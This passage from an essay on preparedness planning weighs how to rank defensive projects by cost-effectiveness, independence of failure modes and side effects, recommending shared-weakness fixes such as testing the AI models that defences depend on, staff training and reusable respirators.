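These gains do not account for cost. Nobody knows how to build a shield against nanobots, so a year of spending on one might achieve nothing, while the same money could buy millions of respirators. For each project, planners should estimate how many percentage points a year's work would add to the chance of being ready before an attack becomes possible, multiply that by the safety gained per point, and divide by the cost.

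Dung and Mai's work also suggests preferring a protection that fails for different reasons from the ones already in place, even if it fails more often than the alternatives. Suppose the existing protection fails 10% of the time. Adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, would leave a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time for unrelated reasons would leave a 2% chance.

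Some projects would help in one field but do harm in another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting access to the most powerful models. This could keep the models from people who would misuse them, but it could also concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and it might leave small utilities without the best tools for finding their own flaws. A planner should therefore calculate a project's effect on every defence and on the common causes, not only on the field paying for it.

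By this method, the next year's money should go first to work that removes shared weaknesses and can be finished within the year. Examples are testing the AI models that several defences rely on, and training staff to run power grids and emergency communications without those models. Reusable respirators also rank highly, because disease alone may be enough to cause a catastrophe and respirators work without power or computers. Grid transformers and other equipment with long delivery times would add no safety within a year, but governments should order them now because any delay in ordering would delay their arrival.
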